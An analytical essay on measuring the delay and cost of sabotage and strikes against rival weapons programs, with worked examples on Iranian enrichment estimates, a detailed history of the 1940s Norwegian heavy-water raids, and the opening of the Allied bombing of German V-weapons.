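# How much delay the sabotage of rival weapons programs has bought, and at what cost

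## What counts as delay, and how its cost is measured

Since the Second World War, governments have repeatedly tried to slow rivals' weapons programs by sending commandos against factories, slipping faulty parts into supply chains, killing scientists, writing malware and dropping bombs. Sabotage includes only the covert or deniable attacks. Open bombing is a strike, and because strikes differ from sabotage in their cost and the responses they provoke, they are useful mainly as a comparison.

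Most well-known cases concern nuclear weapons, from a Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1942 to Iranian enrichment plants in 2025 and 2026. People who cite them usually want to know how much later the program reached its goal and what the attacker spent or lost to delay it. Answering requires some knowledge of how a state makes a bomb and a careful definition of "later".

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material whose atoms will split in a fast chain reaction. Bombs have used two such materials, plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235.

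Mined uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier atom that cannot sustain a chain reaction. To raise the share of uranium-235, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it very fast in a cylinder called a centrifuge. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only a little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade, with each stage feeding the next. Power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

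Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes far more work than going from there to 90 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, a plant has to remove about 965 of the others. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 27 more. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235, so these numbers are approximate.) The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work of reaching 20 percent at about nine tenths of the total. So an attacker who destroys the centrifuges but misses the stockpile of partly enriched uranium leaves most of that work intact.

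Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. A reactor fueled with natural uranium needs a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily, without absorbing too many of them. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, and very pure graphite both work, but ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Once the fuel has spent long enough in the reactor, the state needs a separate chemical plant to dissolve it and extract the plutonium. Even before Iran negotiated limits on its program in the 2010s, its heavy-water reactor at Arak was unfinished and it had no separation plant, which is one reason the Arms Control Association regarded uranium as Iran's readier route.

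The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. An attacker trying to stop uranium enrichment faces a centrifuge plant with thousands of similar machines, and a state that has built one plant knows how to build another, possibly underground. Plutonium is made in a reactor, a single large target that is hard to hide and whose moderator may come from a single factory.

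Engineers then have to make the material into a weapon. In an implosion design, a shell of high explosive squeezes the core evenly until the chain reaction can run. Engineers can develop the explosives and detonators while the plants are still producing material, but they cannot cast and machine the final core until they have the metal.

### Three clocks

Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At that point the uranium is still a gas. The time to a usable weapon also includes turning the gas into metal, shaping the core and assembling a working device. A program is complete later still, when the state has what it set out to build, perhaps a number of warheads that fit on missiles and the plants to make more.

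These can be far apart, as they were for Iran in early 2025. The US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. American agencies estimated that producing the uranium and building a bomb would take three to six months, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026. An arsenal would have taken longer. The Arms Control Association points out that one untested bomb is a poor deterrent. A state that wants several on missiles needs more material, a smaller warhead and very likely some test explosions.

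Press coverage focuses on breakout partly because it gave negotiators an unclassified number to bargain over during the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Congressional Research Service says plainly that breakout does not accurately measure Iran's capability to make weapons. The one-year figure from that period was based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use hidden ones.

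Much of the disagreement over the strikes of June 2025 came from confusing different measures of delay. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the strikes had set the program back "maybe a few months", while the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main sites. Both could be right, because a state may need years to replace its enrichment plants but only months to make one bomb from what survived. Cancian and Park (2025), in *Disentangling the five key questions on Iran's nuclear program*, trace much of the confusion to commentators who were answering different questions.

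A careful estimate can lose its meaning within a day as others repeat it. Slattery and colleagues reported for Reuters that the 2025 strikes had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon from three to six months to nine months to a year, and that the 2026 war had not changed it since. Israel National News called this "breakout time", a different measure, which was under a week before the strikes. The Reuters story said the attack had pushed the timeline back *to* up to a year, but Jordan News' *Limited Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program According to U.S. Intelligence Assessment* said the attack delayed it *by* up to a year. The website Iran Watch, summarising the Reuters story, gave the estimate from before the strikes as nine months. Readers would infer an added delay of three to nine months from the original, up to twelve from Jordan News, and three from Iran Watch.

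Another limitation of these figures is that they count from a decision to build a weapon. US agencies hold that Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, and in 2025 they still judged that it was not building a weapon. On that view Iran had not made the decision, which helps explain why the estimate was nine months to a year in the summer of 2025 and again the following May. An attack on a state in this position changes how long it would need to build a bomb, but changes the date of a bomb only if the state would have chosen to build one.

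### The date nobody observes

Delay is a difference between two dates:

D = T(with attack) − T(without attack)

The delay caused by an attack is the time between the date on which the program would have reached a stated goal without the attack and the date on which it actually reached it. The actual date is sometimes on record, but the other is counterfactual, so no record of it can exist. In some cases the actual date is missing too. Germany and Iraq never built a bomb, so any figure for them has to measure the delay in reaching an intermediate goal, such as a certain stock of heavy water.

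Analysts estimate the missing date in four ways, and each has its own lean.

Output records are the most concrete evidence of delay. If a plant's production rate is known before and after an attack, analysts can convert the shortfall into months. They still have to assume what the plant would have produced without the attack, and they usually assume a constant rate. The Jerusalem Post, writing about Iranian missiles after the strikes of 2026, compared the damage with "an uninterrupted path" from 2,500 missiles to between 3,700 and 4,300 in six months and between 4,900 and 6,100 in a year. (The article calls the six-month figure "additional" missiles, but the numbers are consistent only if they are totals.) These figures match production of 200 to 300 missiles a month, with no month lost to a shortage or a broken machine. Real programs do lose months, so this kind of projection puts T(without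 attack) too early and makes the delay look longer than it was.

Records also cover only what someone could count. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and had still not opened to inspectors in November 2026. If production moves to such a plant after an attack, recorded output collapses even though the true delay may be small. An attack can also end the record altogether. By November 2026 the IAEA had been unable for more than a year to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

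Archives and interviews often become available only decades later. They sometimes contain the program's own schedule, which is probably the best available estimate of T(without attack). But schedules are optimistic. Large technical projects slip even without sabotage, so a historian who takes the schedule at face value will attribute to the attack some delay that would have happened anyway. Recollections can also be biased. A scientist whose project failed may prefer to blame the saboteurs, or to say that he never wanted it to succeed, and a retired saboteur has a strong motive to believe that the operation mattered. The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because archives open most fully after a regime has fallen, and the best-documented programs are therefore often ones that never finished.

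Officials' claims appear soonest and are the least reliable, because the attacker's government wants the attack to have worked. Ten days after American bombers hit Iran in June 2025, the Pentagon's spokesman said the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by one to two years, "probably closer to two years" (AFP, *US strikes set back Iran nuclear program by up to two years*, 2025). That was several times the leaked estimate from the Pentagon's own intelligence agency. A few days earlier, Nephew had written in *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?* (2025) that it was too soon to say exactly how large the setback was, and the same seems true of any estimate made so soon after an attack.

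The target's officials may also play down the damage to show that the country is unbowed, or play it up to avoid a second attack. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. That may be true, but a government that wanted the bombing to stop would also be expected to say it.

The Arms Control Association notes that analysts often calculate breakout from worst-case assumptions, in which few machines break, engineers reconfigure the cascades quickly, and little material is wasted. An intelligence estimate made this way before an attack is sensible as a warning but too early as a value for T(without attack). If the analyst then judges the damaged program by more realistic standards, part of the measured delay comes from the change of method.

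### Critical path and slack

Sabotage can damage a program without delaying it. Suppose a state needs 36 months to produce its fissile material and 30 months to design the weapon, and works on both at once. Ignoring final assembly, the bomb is ready in month 36. Producing the material is the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the project's finishing date. Design has six months of slack, so it can slip by that much without delaying the bomb.

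If an attack adds 8 months to the design work, design finishes in month 38 instead of month 30. The bomb comes only 2 months late, because the material would not have been ready until month 36 anyway. If the attack instead adds 8 months to the production of material, the bomb comes in month 44, which is 8 months late. An attack that added only 5 months to design would not delay the bomb, because design would finish in month 35, before the material was ready.

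An attacker can use up the slack. After the first attack on design, design takes 38 months and has become the critical path, so a second attack of the same size delays the bomb by the full 8 months, to month 46. A campaign can therefore cause more delay than its first attack would suggest, provided that the target does not adapt. Usually the target can adapt, by putting more people and money on the late task or switching to another method. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) includes both responses in a formal model of such attacks.

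The Iranian figures from before June 2025 followed a similar pattern, with the tasks reversed. Iran was less than a week from having enough weapons-grade uranium. In 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the remaining steps to a weapon would take about a year, and earlier American estimates had assumed that Iran could do both kinds of work in parallel. If so, the weapon work determined when a first bomb would be ready, and an attack on the centrifuges alone would have had to set enrichment back by most of a year before it delayed that bomb at all. This calculation is too simple, because some of the weapon work has to wait for the uranium metal, and the later estimate of three to six months leaves much less slack. Still, it shows why a count of destroyed centrifuges is a poor guide to delay. Satellite images can show a collapsed hall, but the delay also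 depends on how much slack a secret program has, which outsiders seldom know.

### What an attack costs

The attacker's cost is everything that the attacker spent or lost, including intelligence, failed attempts and lives. Three measures set it against something else.

The destruction-to-construction ratio is the attacker's cost divided by the target's cost of rebuilding what was destroyed. A ratio below 1 means that destroying cost less than rebuilding. The program share is the attacker's cost divided by the total cost of the program under attack. The cost per month of delay is the attacker's cost divided by the delay D, in months.

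Suppose each attack in the example above costs 5 million, in any currency, and the target must spend 20 million to rebuild what it lost.

| | Attack on design | Attack on material |
|---|---|---|
| Months added to the task | 8 | 8 |
| Delay to the bomb, in months | 2 | 8 |
| Destruction-to-construction ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost per month of delay, in millions | 2.5 | 0.625 |

The ratio is 0.25 in both columns, but a month of delay costs four times as much in the first. An attack that delayed nothing would also have a ratio of 0.25, because the ratio compares the cost of destruction with the cost of construction and does not measure time. To conclude from a cheap attack that the program was easy to hold up, one also needs the cost per month of delay.

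The program share, unlike the ratio, indicates whether a state with a small budget could afford to obstruct one with a large budget. If the whole program in the example costs 200 million, the share is 2.5 percent for either attack. Since an attack normally destroys only part of a program, the share is lower than the ratio, often much lower, and quoting the share instead of the ratio makes destruction look cheaper than it was.

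Published costs for attacks are nearly always incomplete, and most of the omissions make the attack look cheaper than it was. The most obvious omission is intelligence, since somebody had to find the plant, learn which part of it mattered and perhaps recruit a person inside. If that cost another 5 million in the example, the ratio would double to 0.5. Intelligence costs are rarely public, though The Business Times reports that the US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. But a spy network or a satellite serves many purposes over many years, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of its cost to assign to one operation.

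Failed attempts matter at least as much. If three attacks fail for each one that works, and every attempt costs 5 million, each success costs 20 million and the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1. The calculation leaves out failures that stay secret, so a ratio based on famous successes is probably too low, by an amount that nobody outside the services can estimate.

Retaliation can cost far more than the attack itself. During the open war that began in February 2026, Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and blocked some 20 percent of the world's oil supplies, according to Slattery and colleagues. In September, American intelligence still assessed that Tehran was counting on that leverage, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). If even a small part of this is counted as a cost of slowing Iran's nuclear program, the ratio for those strikes could be far above 1. How much to count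 is a matter of judgement, since the war had other aims and most of the American bombing was directed at conventional targets. A saboteur who stays hidden may escape retaliation altogether, which is a large part of the appeal of sabotage. A ratio in money alone also leaves out losses that have no price, such as deaths and lost diplomatic goodwill. Brown and colleagues list goodwill with money and labor among the resources an attacker can run short of.

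After an attack, a government may dig tunnels, hire guards and vet its suppliers again. Some would count this spending as damage because the attacker forced it, and another 10 million in the example would lower the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.17. Strictly, it does not belong in the ratio, because it does not rebuild anything that was destroyed. The added protection also makes the next attack more expensive. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Slattery and colleagues that Iran's nuclear material is probably in deep underground sites that US munitions cannot reach. If protection triples the cost of the next attack to 15 million and the damage is the same as before, the ratio for that attack rises to 0.75.

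An attack can also make the target try harder. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, argues that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor set off a far more determined Iraqi effort to get the bomb, though historians disagree about that case. This kind of backlash doesn't change the destruction-to-construction ratio, because the damage and its cost stay the same, but it brings T(with attack) forward, so each month of delay costs more. If the extra effort saves more time than the damage took away, D is negative, meaning the rival gets the bomb sooner than it would have without the attack.

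## Raids on Norwegian heavy water, 1942–1944

Between November 1942 and February 1944, the Allies attacked a Norwegian factory or its shipments four times to keep heavy water from German physicists. In popular accounts, these attacks stopped a Nazi atomic bomb. That claim is easier to test than most claims about sabotaged weapons programs, because Germany lost the war and an American intelligence mission took 394 secret reports by German scientists. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes suggests in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) that the attacks were the first attempt to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by military force.

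### Why German physicists needed heavy water

When war began in September 1939, the German Army's ordnance office took charge of uranium research. That winter Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, reported that the most reliable reactor would use enriched uranium and ordinary water. Enrichment cost too much, so he was left with natural uranium and either heavy water or carbon as the moderator.

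Carbon would work only if it absorbed few enough neutrons. Physicists express this absorption as a capture cross section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, given here in millibarns. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a chain reaction became impossible above 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere of the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and measured how far neutrons traveled through it. They burned some of the graphite, measured the ash's absorption, and subtracted it. They got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, give or take 1, and Bothe advised against graphite.

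Many histories blame the German project's failure on its rejection of graphite. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of wartime reactors, calls this an experimental error that forced the Germans to depend on Norway, and Harris (2016), in *A daring raid*, writes that graphite would have worked just as well. If so, the physicists could have replaced their lost heavy water with graphite but did not realize it.

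Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data and got about 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, where he had calculated 9.2 before subtracting the ash. The best American graphite came to 4.1. Most of the gap was due to boron, a strong absorber that ordinary heat treatment does not remove. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania, while Siemens had lost its imported American coke in January 1940 and Germany was short of every other kind. A reactor of Siemens graphite would have had to be impractically large. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied something purer, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of the heat treatment. Their case looks stronger because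 it rests on wartime measurements, while the other side's rests largely on what people said after the war. German physicists therefore had no easy substitute for heavy water.

They also had no second source of heavy water. A ton of ordinary water holds about 150 grams of it. An electric current splits ordinary water several times more readily than heavy water, so the heavy water collects in what remains. Because there is so little to begin with, producing one liter enriched to 10 percent takes 2,700 liters of water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998). Only a company already splitting water on a huge scale could afford this. Norsk Hydro was doing so at Vemork, near the town of Rjukan, where it used cheap hydroelectricity to make hydrogen for fertilizer in the world's largest plant of this type. From 1934 it also collected heavy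 water in the plant's cellar.

Germany occupied Norway in April 1940 and raised heavy water production at Vemork from about 20 liters a year to about a ton. Figures for the winter of 1941–42 range from 83 kilograms a month, equivalent to the Army's ton a year, to about 120. Hydro's company history, *1943 the heroes of telemark*, gives 100. German physicists thought a reactor would need 4 to 5 tons, which is about four years' output at 100 kilograms a month, but the Army was preparing to raise Vemork's capacity to 4 or 5 tons a year, enough for one reactor annually.

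### Five operations

The French acted before there was anything to sabotage. In March 1940 Lieutenant Allier of French military intelligence persuaded Norsk Hydro to hand over its whole stock of heavy water, 185 kilograms in 26 cans. He booked himself on two flights at once, one to Amsterdam and one to Scotland, and took the cans on the flight to Scotland. German aircraft forced the Amsterdam flight to land at Hamburg, where the Germans searched it. When France fell that June, the physicist Hans von Halban took the cans out through Bordeaux on a British coal ship. Nobody died, and France paid for the heavy water after the war.

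The loss hampered early German experiments. That spring the chemist Paul Harteck could not get enough heavy water for a test reactor and used 15 tons of dry ice instead. Reed describes a Leipzig experiment in the late summer or autumn of 1941 that used some 160 kilograms of heavy water. The captured stock could have supplied that amount a year or more earlier. But once production had risen, Vemork replaced 185 kilograms in about two months.

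The British decided to attack the plant itself in the spring of 1942. Their first attempt, Operation Freshman, failed. Four Norwegians were to parachute in and prepare a landing site for 34 British soldiers, who would come by glider. *The Vemork Action*, a memoir by Helberg, one of the four, shows how much effort even the preparations took. An engine fire and then fog turned back their first two flights. They jumped on October 18 but landed in the wrong place, and spent more than two weeks hauling their equipment across ground that a good skier could cover in a day or so. On the night of November 19, two Halifax bombers set out from Scotland, each towing a glider. Both gliders and one bomber crashed in bad weather. Forty-one soldiers and airmen died, some in the crashes and the rest killed by their German captors.

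Freshman destroyed no heavy water, and the Germans found a map in the wreckage that identified Vemork as the target. They then searched every house in Rjukan, doubled the sentries, laid mines and installed floodlights. The four Norwegians hid on the mountain plateau for three more months, living for a time on oats and moss and later on reindeer.

Six more Norwegians under Joachim Rønneberg joined them for Operation Gunnerside. A January flight failed to find the reception party. The February flight dropped the men many kilometers off target, and a snowstorm then held them up for most of a week. Late on February 27, 1943, nine men climbed into the gorge below the factory, crossed the river and came up on the side the Germans had left almost unguarded. Two of them crawled into the cellar through a cable tunnel, and a third came in through a window. They used about 4.5 kilograms of explosive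 against the 18 cells that formed the last stage of production. A German guard came out after the explosion, looked around with a torch and went back inside. No one was hurt, and all the saboteurs escaped.

Germany lost about 500 kilograms of heavy water in the explosion. Njølstad and colleagues estimate that the plant took one and a half to two months to repair, which fits the statement in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017) that the equipment was working again by May 1943. Njølstad and colleagues also report that heavy water production stopped for five months. Both figures can be right because water is enriched gradually as it passes through a long series of cells, so a rebuilt final stage probably had little to deliver until the cells had filled with enriched water again.

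General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, thought the job was only half done and wanted the factory bombed. Leif Tronstad, the Norwegian chemist who had helped design the heavy-water plant and now planned its sabotage from London, had argued against bombing since 1942. He warned that a hit on the ammonia tanks could kill people in Rjukan and that the cellar lay under too much concrete for bombs to destroy it. On November 16, 1943, the Americans sent between 140 and 173 heavy bombers against the factory. The raid killed 21 or 22 Norwegians and wrecked parts of the factory, the power station and the water pipes but, as Tronstad had predicted, barely damaged the cellar.

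The strike still ended production. The Germans feared that more raids would disrupt other production at the site, so they decided to move the remaining heavy water, much of it only partly concentrated, to Germany. On February 20, 1944, three saboteurs sank the railway ferry *Hydro* as it carried the cargo across Lake Tinn, killing fourteen Norwegians and four Germans. The drums held water of different concentrations, probably equivalent to hundreds of kilograms of pure heavy water.

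The four Allied operations thus killed at least 80 people, of whom 35 or 36 were Norwegians killed by their own side's attacks.

### How much heavy water Germany lost

The Gunnerside raid stopped production for five months, which at 100 kilograms a month meant a loss of about 500 kilograms of heavy water. About 500 kilograms were also lost when the cells blew up. These may not be separate losses, since a writer might quote one figure for everything lost in the raid. The raid set back the German stockpile by five months if they are the same and ten if they are separate, either of which is much longer than the repair time.

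Between the bombing in November 1943 and the German surrender in May 1945, Vemork would have made another 1.8 tons at the same rate. Adding the loss from Gunnerside brings the total to 2.3 to 2.8 tons, not counting the ferry. Njølstad and colleagues report a separate estimate by Jomar Brun, who had been the company's head of hydrogen research and helped the saboteurs. He calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons from Vemork and might have received about twice as much without the attacks. The two estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because the first assumes a steady rate of output and Brun's probably does too.

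Germany had received about 2.5 tons of heavy water by the end of 1943 and would have had 3 to 3.5 tons without Gunnerside. At 100 kilograms a month, it would then have reached 4 tons between about April and September 1944, and 5 tons between about February and July 1945. If 4 tons was enough for a reactor and Gunnerside's losses were at the high end, the attacks delayed a full charge by more than a year. If the physicists needed 5 tons and the losses were at the low end, the war would have ended before Germany had enough, even without the attacks.

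The loss looks bigger if the planned expansion is included. If new equipment had produced 4 to 5 tons a year from the middle of 1943, Germany could have had enough heavy water for its reactor around the end of that year. But the equipment was still under construction at the end of 1942 and might not have been working on time.

The last German experiment gives a more direct measure of how much heavy water the program lacked. In the spring of 1945 Heisenberg's team assembled the B-VIII reactor in a rock-cut cellar at Haigerloch, in southern Germany. Reed reports that it contained 1.5 tons of heavy water and 664 cubes of uranium, and that it came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but did not reach one. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944, had a tank that held about 6.3 tons, but it ran at 300 kilowatts, and merely starting a chain reaction takes less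 heavy water. By the German estimate of 4 to 5 tons, B-VIII was 2.5 to 3.5 tons short. Given how close it came, the real gap must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

If Brun is right, Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water, yet only 1.5 went into its largest reactor, which leaves a ton to explain. Moisture from the air had diluted some of the stock. Two rival groups, Heisenberg's and one under the Army physicist Kurt Diebner, ran separate reactor experiments until nearly the end of the war, and their superiors never made them merge. Reed thinks the program was badly managed in general. If someone had pooled the heavy water and kept it sealed, Heisenberg might have gained as much as he probably lost to Gunnerside.

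Allied bombing and the evacuation of Berlin also affected the date of the experiment, and more heavy water would have been of little use during the move. The bombing had driven the physicists out of the city in stages from the summer of 1943. The remaining team was preparing B-VIII for a bunker there when the order to evacuate came on January 30, 1945. The material went first to Diebner's laboratory in central Germany, and Heisenberg had to lobby to get it to Haigerloch, which took most of another month.

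### Whether the loss delayed a bomb

A reactor was only a step towards a bomb, and by the time of the first raid, Operation Freshman, in November 1942, the German authorities had decided not to take the later steps. On December 5, 1941, with German troops stuck outside Moscow, the official in charge told the research institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. Eleven days later the Army resolved to cut its funding and hand the project back to civilians. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved modest construction. He later wrote that he had given up the idea of a bomb by that autumn, after physicists told him that it would take three or four years.

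Speer and Heisenberg both had reasons after the war to tell the story this way. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Gottstein, 2016) goes further and says that Heisenberg was happy to be confined to a small reactor, a claim one would expect a physicist from the losing side to make about himself. But the evidence for the decision does not depend on anyone's memory, because the Army's own review of February 1942 and the paperwork of the handover survive. German funding also stayed small, while the Americans spent nearly $2 billion. The German project never had more than 70 scientists, only 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor.

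The Americans took 26 months to get from their first chain reaction, in December 1942, to shipping plutonium from their production reactors, in February 1945, with almost unlimited money and no bombing. If the raids had never happened, and a working reactor in the spring of 1944 had changed Speer's mind, Germany at the same pace would have had plutonium in the middle of 1946, more than a year after it surrendered. Even if the expansion at Vemork had gone perfectly and the reactor had started at the end of 1943, the first plutonium would have come in early 1946.

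A first German reactor would not have made enough plutonium for a bomb. The American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which reached 4 megawatts, produced a little over 320 grams in about 13 months, or 4 percent of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb came from reactors designed for 250 megawatts each. Germany had no plans on that scale, and its scientists had apparently done little work on how to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The other route to a bomb, enriched uranium, does not need heavy water.

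The shortage of heavy water therefore did not delay a German bomb. It came much closer to delaying the small reactor that the physicists were still trying to build, but the shortage was partly Germany's own choice. At the end of 1941 Harteck and a colleague proposed a heavy-water plant on German soil, and the Army's review judged that it could feasibly produce many times Norway's output. The ordnance office preferred Vemork because it was cheaper. When the project finally turned to a German plant, it stalled in disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over price and patents. The Americans faced a similar problem and agreed in July 1942 to pay for a plant at Trail, British Columbia, which cost $2.8 million and started production in January 1944. A German government that badly wanted a reactor could have done something similar, and the attacks on Vemork would then have mattered far less.

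The contrary view, which has a large audience, overstates what the sabotage achieved. *Operation Gunnerside*, an essay in Scientific American, holds that it put German scientists months behind, allowed the United States to overtake them, and may well have prevented a German victory. A delay of months is about right for heavy water, but the United States was already ahead, since Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had been working for almost three months when Rønneberg's men entered the cellar. The delay is also unlikely to have prevented a German victory, because a few months matter only to a program that close to success, and Germany's was years away even on generous assumptions.

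Most of the historians think the raids achieved less. Grimnes, who is plainly fond of the raid, finds that all four operations together had only a modest effect on German nuclear research and none on the failure to build a bomb. Per Dahl, who wrote a history of heavy water, calls Gunnerside "a qualified success". In a review of Neal Bascomb's history of the sabotage, Harris reports that Bascomb also considers the effect limited, with a few months' lost production as one problem among many.

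Bascomb defends the raid on the grounds that the Allies could not have known any of this. In the spring of 1942 British intelligence could establish only that the Germans were still working on uranium and wanted more heavy water. The Allies were themselves trying to build a bomb and assumed the worst about the enemy. Given that, it was reasonable to accept the loss of some lives and aircraft to close off one German route to a bomb. This is a good argument for having ordered Gunnerside, though it doesn't show how much delay the raid caused. It is weaker for the later operations, since by the spring of 1943 the British were coming to believe that Germany did not expect a bomb in time for the war. That belief was not firm, and British analysts still found German intentions very hard to judge in November 1944. Njølstad's introduction credits the raids with removing the Allies' remaining fears,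 which is hard to reconcile with this continuing uncertainty.

### What the attacks cost

No published account seems to give the cost of the operations, so any estimate must rely on assumptions. The assumptions here, in 1940s dollars, are $250,000 for a heavy bomber, $5,000 to $20,000 for each flight to Norway, and $10,000 to $20,000 a year to train, equip and supply an agent.

Gunnerside and its advance party involved ten men for about half a year and at least five flights, which comes to $0.1 million to $0.2 million. Freshman cost perhaps $0.3 million to $0.5 million, mostly for the lost bomber. The 140 to 173 sorties of November 1943 come to $0.7 million to $3.5 million, excluding any aircraft lost. Sinking the ferry took three men and a small amount of explosives.

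The cost of rebuilding can be estimated from the Trail plant, which cost $2.8 million and had a capacity of about 6 tons a year. At that rate, equipment on the scale of Vemork's should have cost about $0.5 million, and Gunnerside destroyed only the last stage of it. Replacing 500 kilograms of heavy water would have cost about $60,000 at Trail's running costs, or $250,000 at the pre-war price of 50 cents a gram. Gunnerside therefore did between $0.2 million and $0.8 million of damage. Waltham puts Norsk Hydro's damage over the whole war at 16 million kroner, or $3 million to $4 million at four to five kroner to the dollar. The bombing must have caused most of that.

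| Operation | Attacker's cost, $ million | Deaths | Cost of replacing the loss, $ million | Destruction-to-construction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshman | 0.3–0.5 | 41 | 0 | – |
| Gunnerside | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.1–1 |
| Freshman and Gunnerside together | 0.4–0.7 | 41 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Bombing, November 1943 (strike) | 0.7–3.5 | 21–22 | 3–4 | 0.2–1.2 |
| Ferry *Hydro* | under 0.05 | 18 | 0.1–0.3 | under 0.5 |

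These ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and they leave out the deaths. Still, if the failed attempt is counted, the British may have spent more to break the cells than it cost to replace them, although Gunnerside alone looks cheap. The low ratio for the bombing also makes it look more effective than it was, because nearly all of the damage was to things other than heavy-water equipment. Including intelligence would add less to the cost here than in most cases, because Tronstad had helped design the plant and people who worked there kept London informed. Rønneberg was certain that no other sabotage operation in wartime Europe had intelligence as good, so the case is a poor guide to what a saboteur would normally have to spend on it.

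The operations' cost as a share of the program's is even harder to estimate, because Waltham gives the size of the German project in people, not money. If each of its 40 to 70 scientists cost $5,000 to $15,000 a year, including laboratory and materials, the project cost $1 million to $6 million over five and a half years. This excludes Norsk Hydro's own spending on the plant, because the Germans made the company pay for the expansion and never paid for the heavy water. On that basis, the three covert operations cost about 7 to 75 percent of what the German project did. If the bombing is included, the Allies may have spent more than Germany. The covert operations would have cost less than 0.05 percent of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, but sabotaging one plant would not have delayed that project for long, because it pursued graphite, heavy water and enrichment at once and had four heavy-water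 plants.

The delay estimates are more reliable than the cost estimates. Gunnerside almost certainly deprived the German stockpile of five to ten months of production, at a cost of $40,000 to $140,000 per month lost, including Freshman. Together, the attacks may have delayed a small working reactor by between zero and somewhat over a year before the war ended. The range is wide because nobody knows how much more heavy water B-VIII needed. The attacks very probably did not delay a German bomb at all, so no cost per month of bomb delay can be calculated.

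## Bombing of the German V-weapons, 1943–1944

In August 1943, the Allies began an air campaign against two new German weapons. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried almost a ton of explosive about 150 miles and dived once it had covered a preset distance. The V-2 was a 46-foot rocket, fueled by alcohol and liquid oxygen, that carried a similar warhead about 200 miles and fell faster than sound, so no defense could stop it in flight.

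These strikes make a good comparison for sabotage because investigators could study both sides' records after the war, and because both weapons entered service, so the dates are known. The first V-1 to hit London landed on June 13, 1944, according to *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the American official history. The first V-2 hit London on September 8.

### The raid on Peenemünde

Germany developed the V-1 and the V-2 at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. British agents reported rocket trials there from late 1942, and reconnaissance aircraft photographed the rockets in June 1943. British experts knew little about liquid fuels, so they assumed the rocket used solid fuel and calculated that it would weigh 60 to 100 tons, with a warhead of 2 to 8 tons. The Ministry of Home Security had already estimated that if a ten-ton warhead hit London every hour for a month, 108,000 people might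 die, before allowing for evacuation. The V-2 actually weighed 13 tons, with a warhead of just under one ton. Much of the later Allied effort against the weapons makes sense only in light of these overestimates.

On the night of August 17, 1943, Britain sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde and lost 40 bombers. Of the 290 airmen missing, 245 had died and 45 had been captured. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, gives 735 deaths on the ground. Other counts give about 180 Germans and 500 to 732 forced laborers killed, many of the laborers because the first target markers fell on their camp. The bombs wrecked many buildings and killed some senior technicians but missed the wind tunnel.

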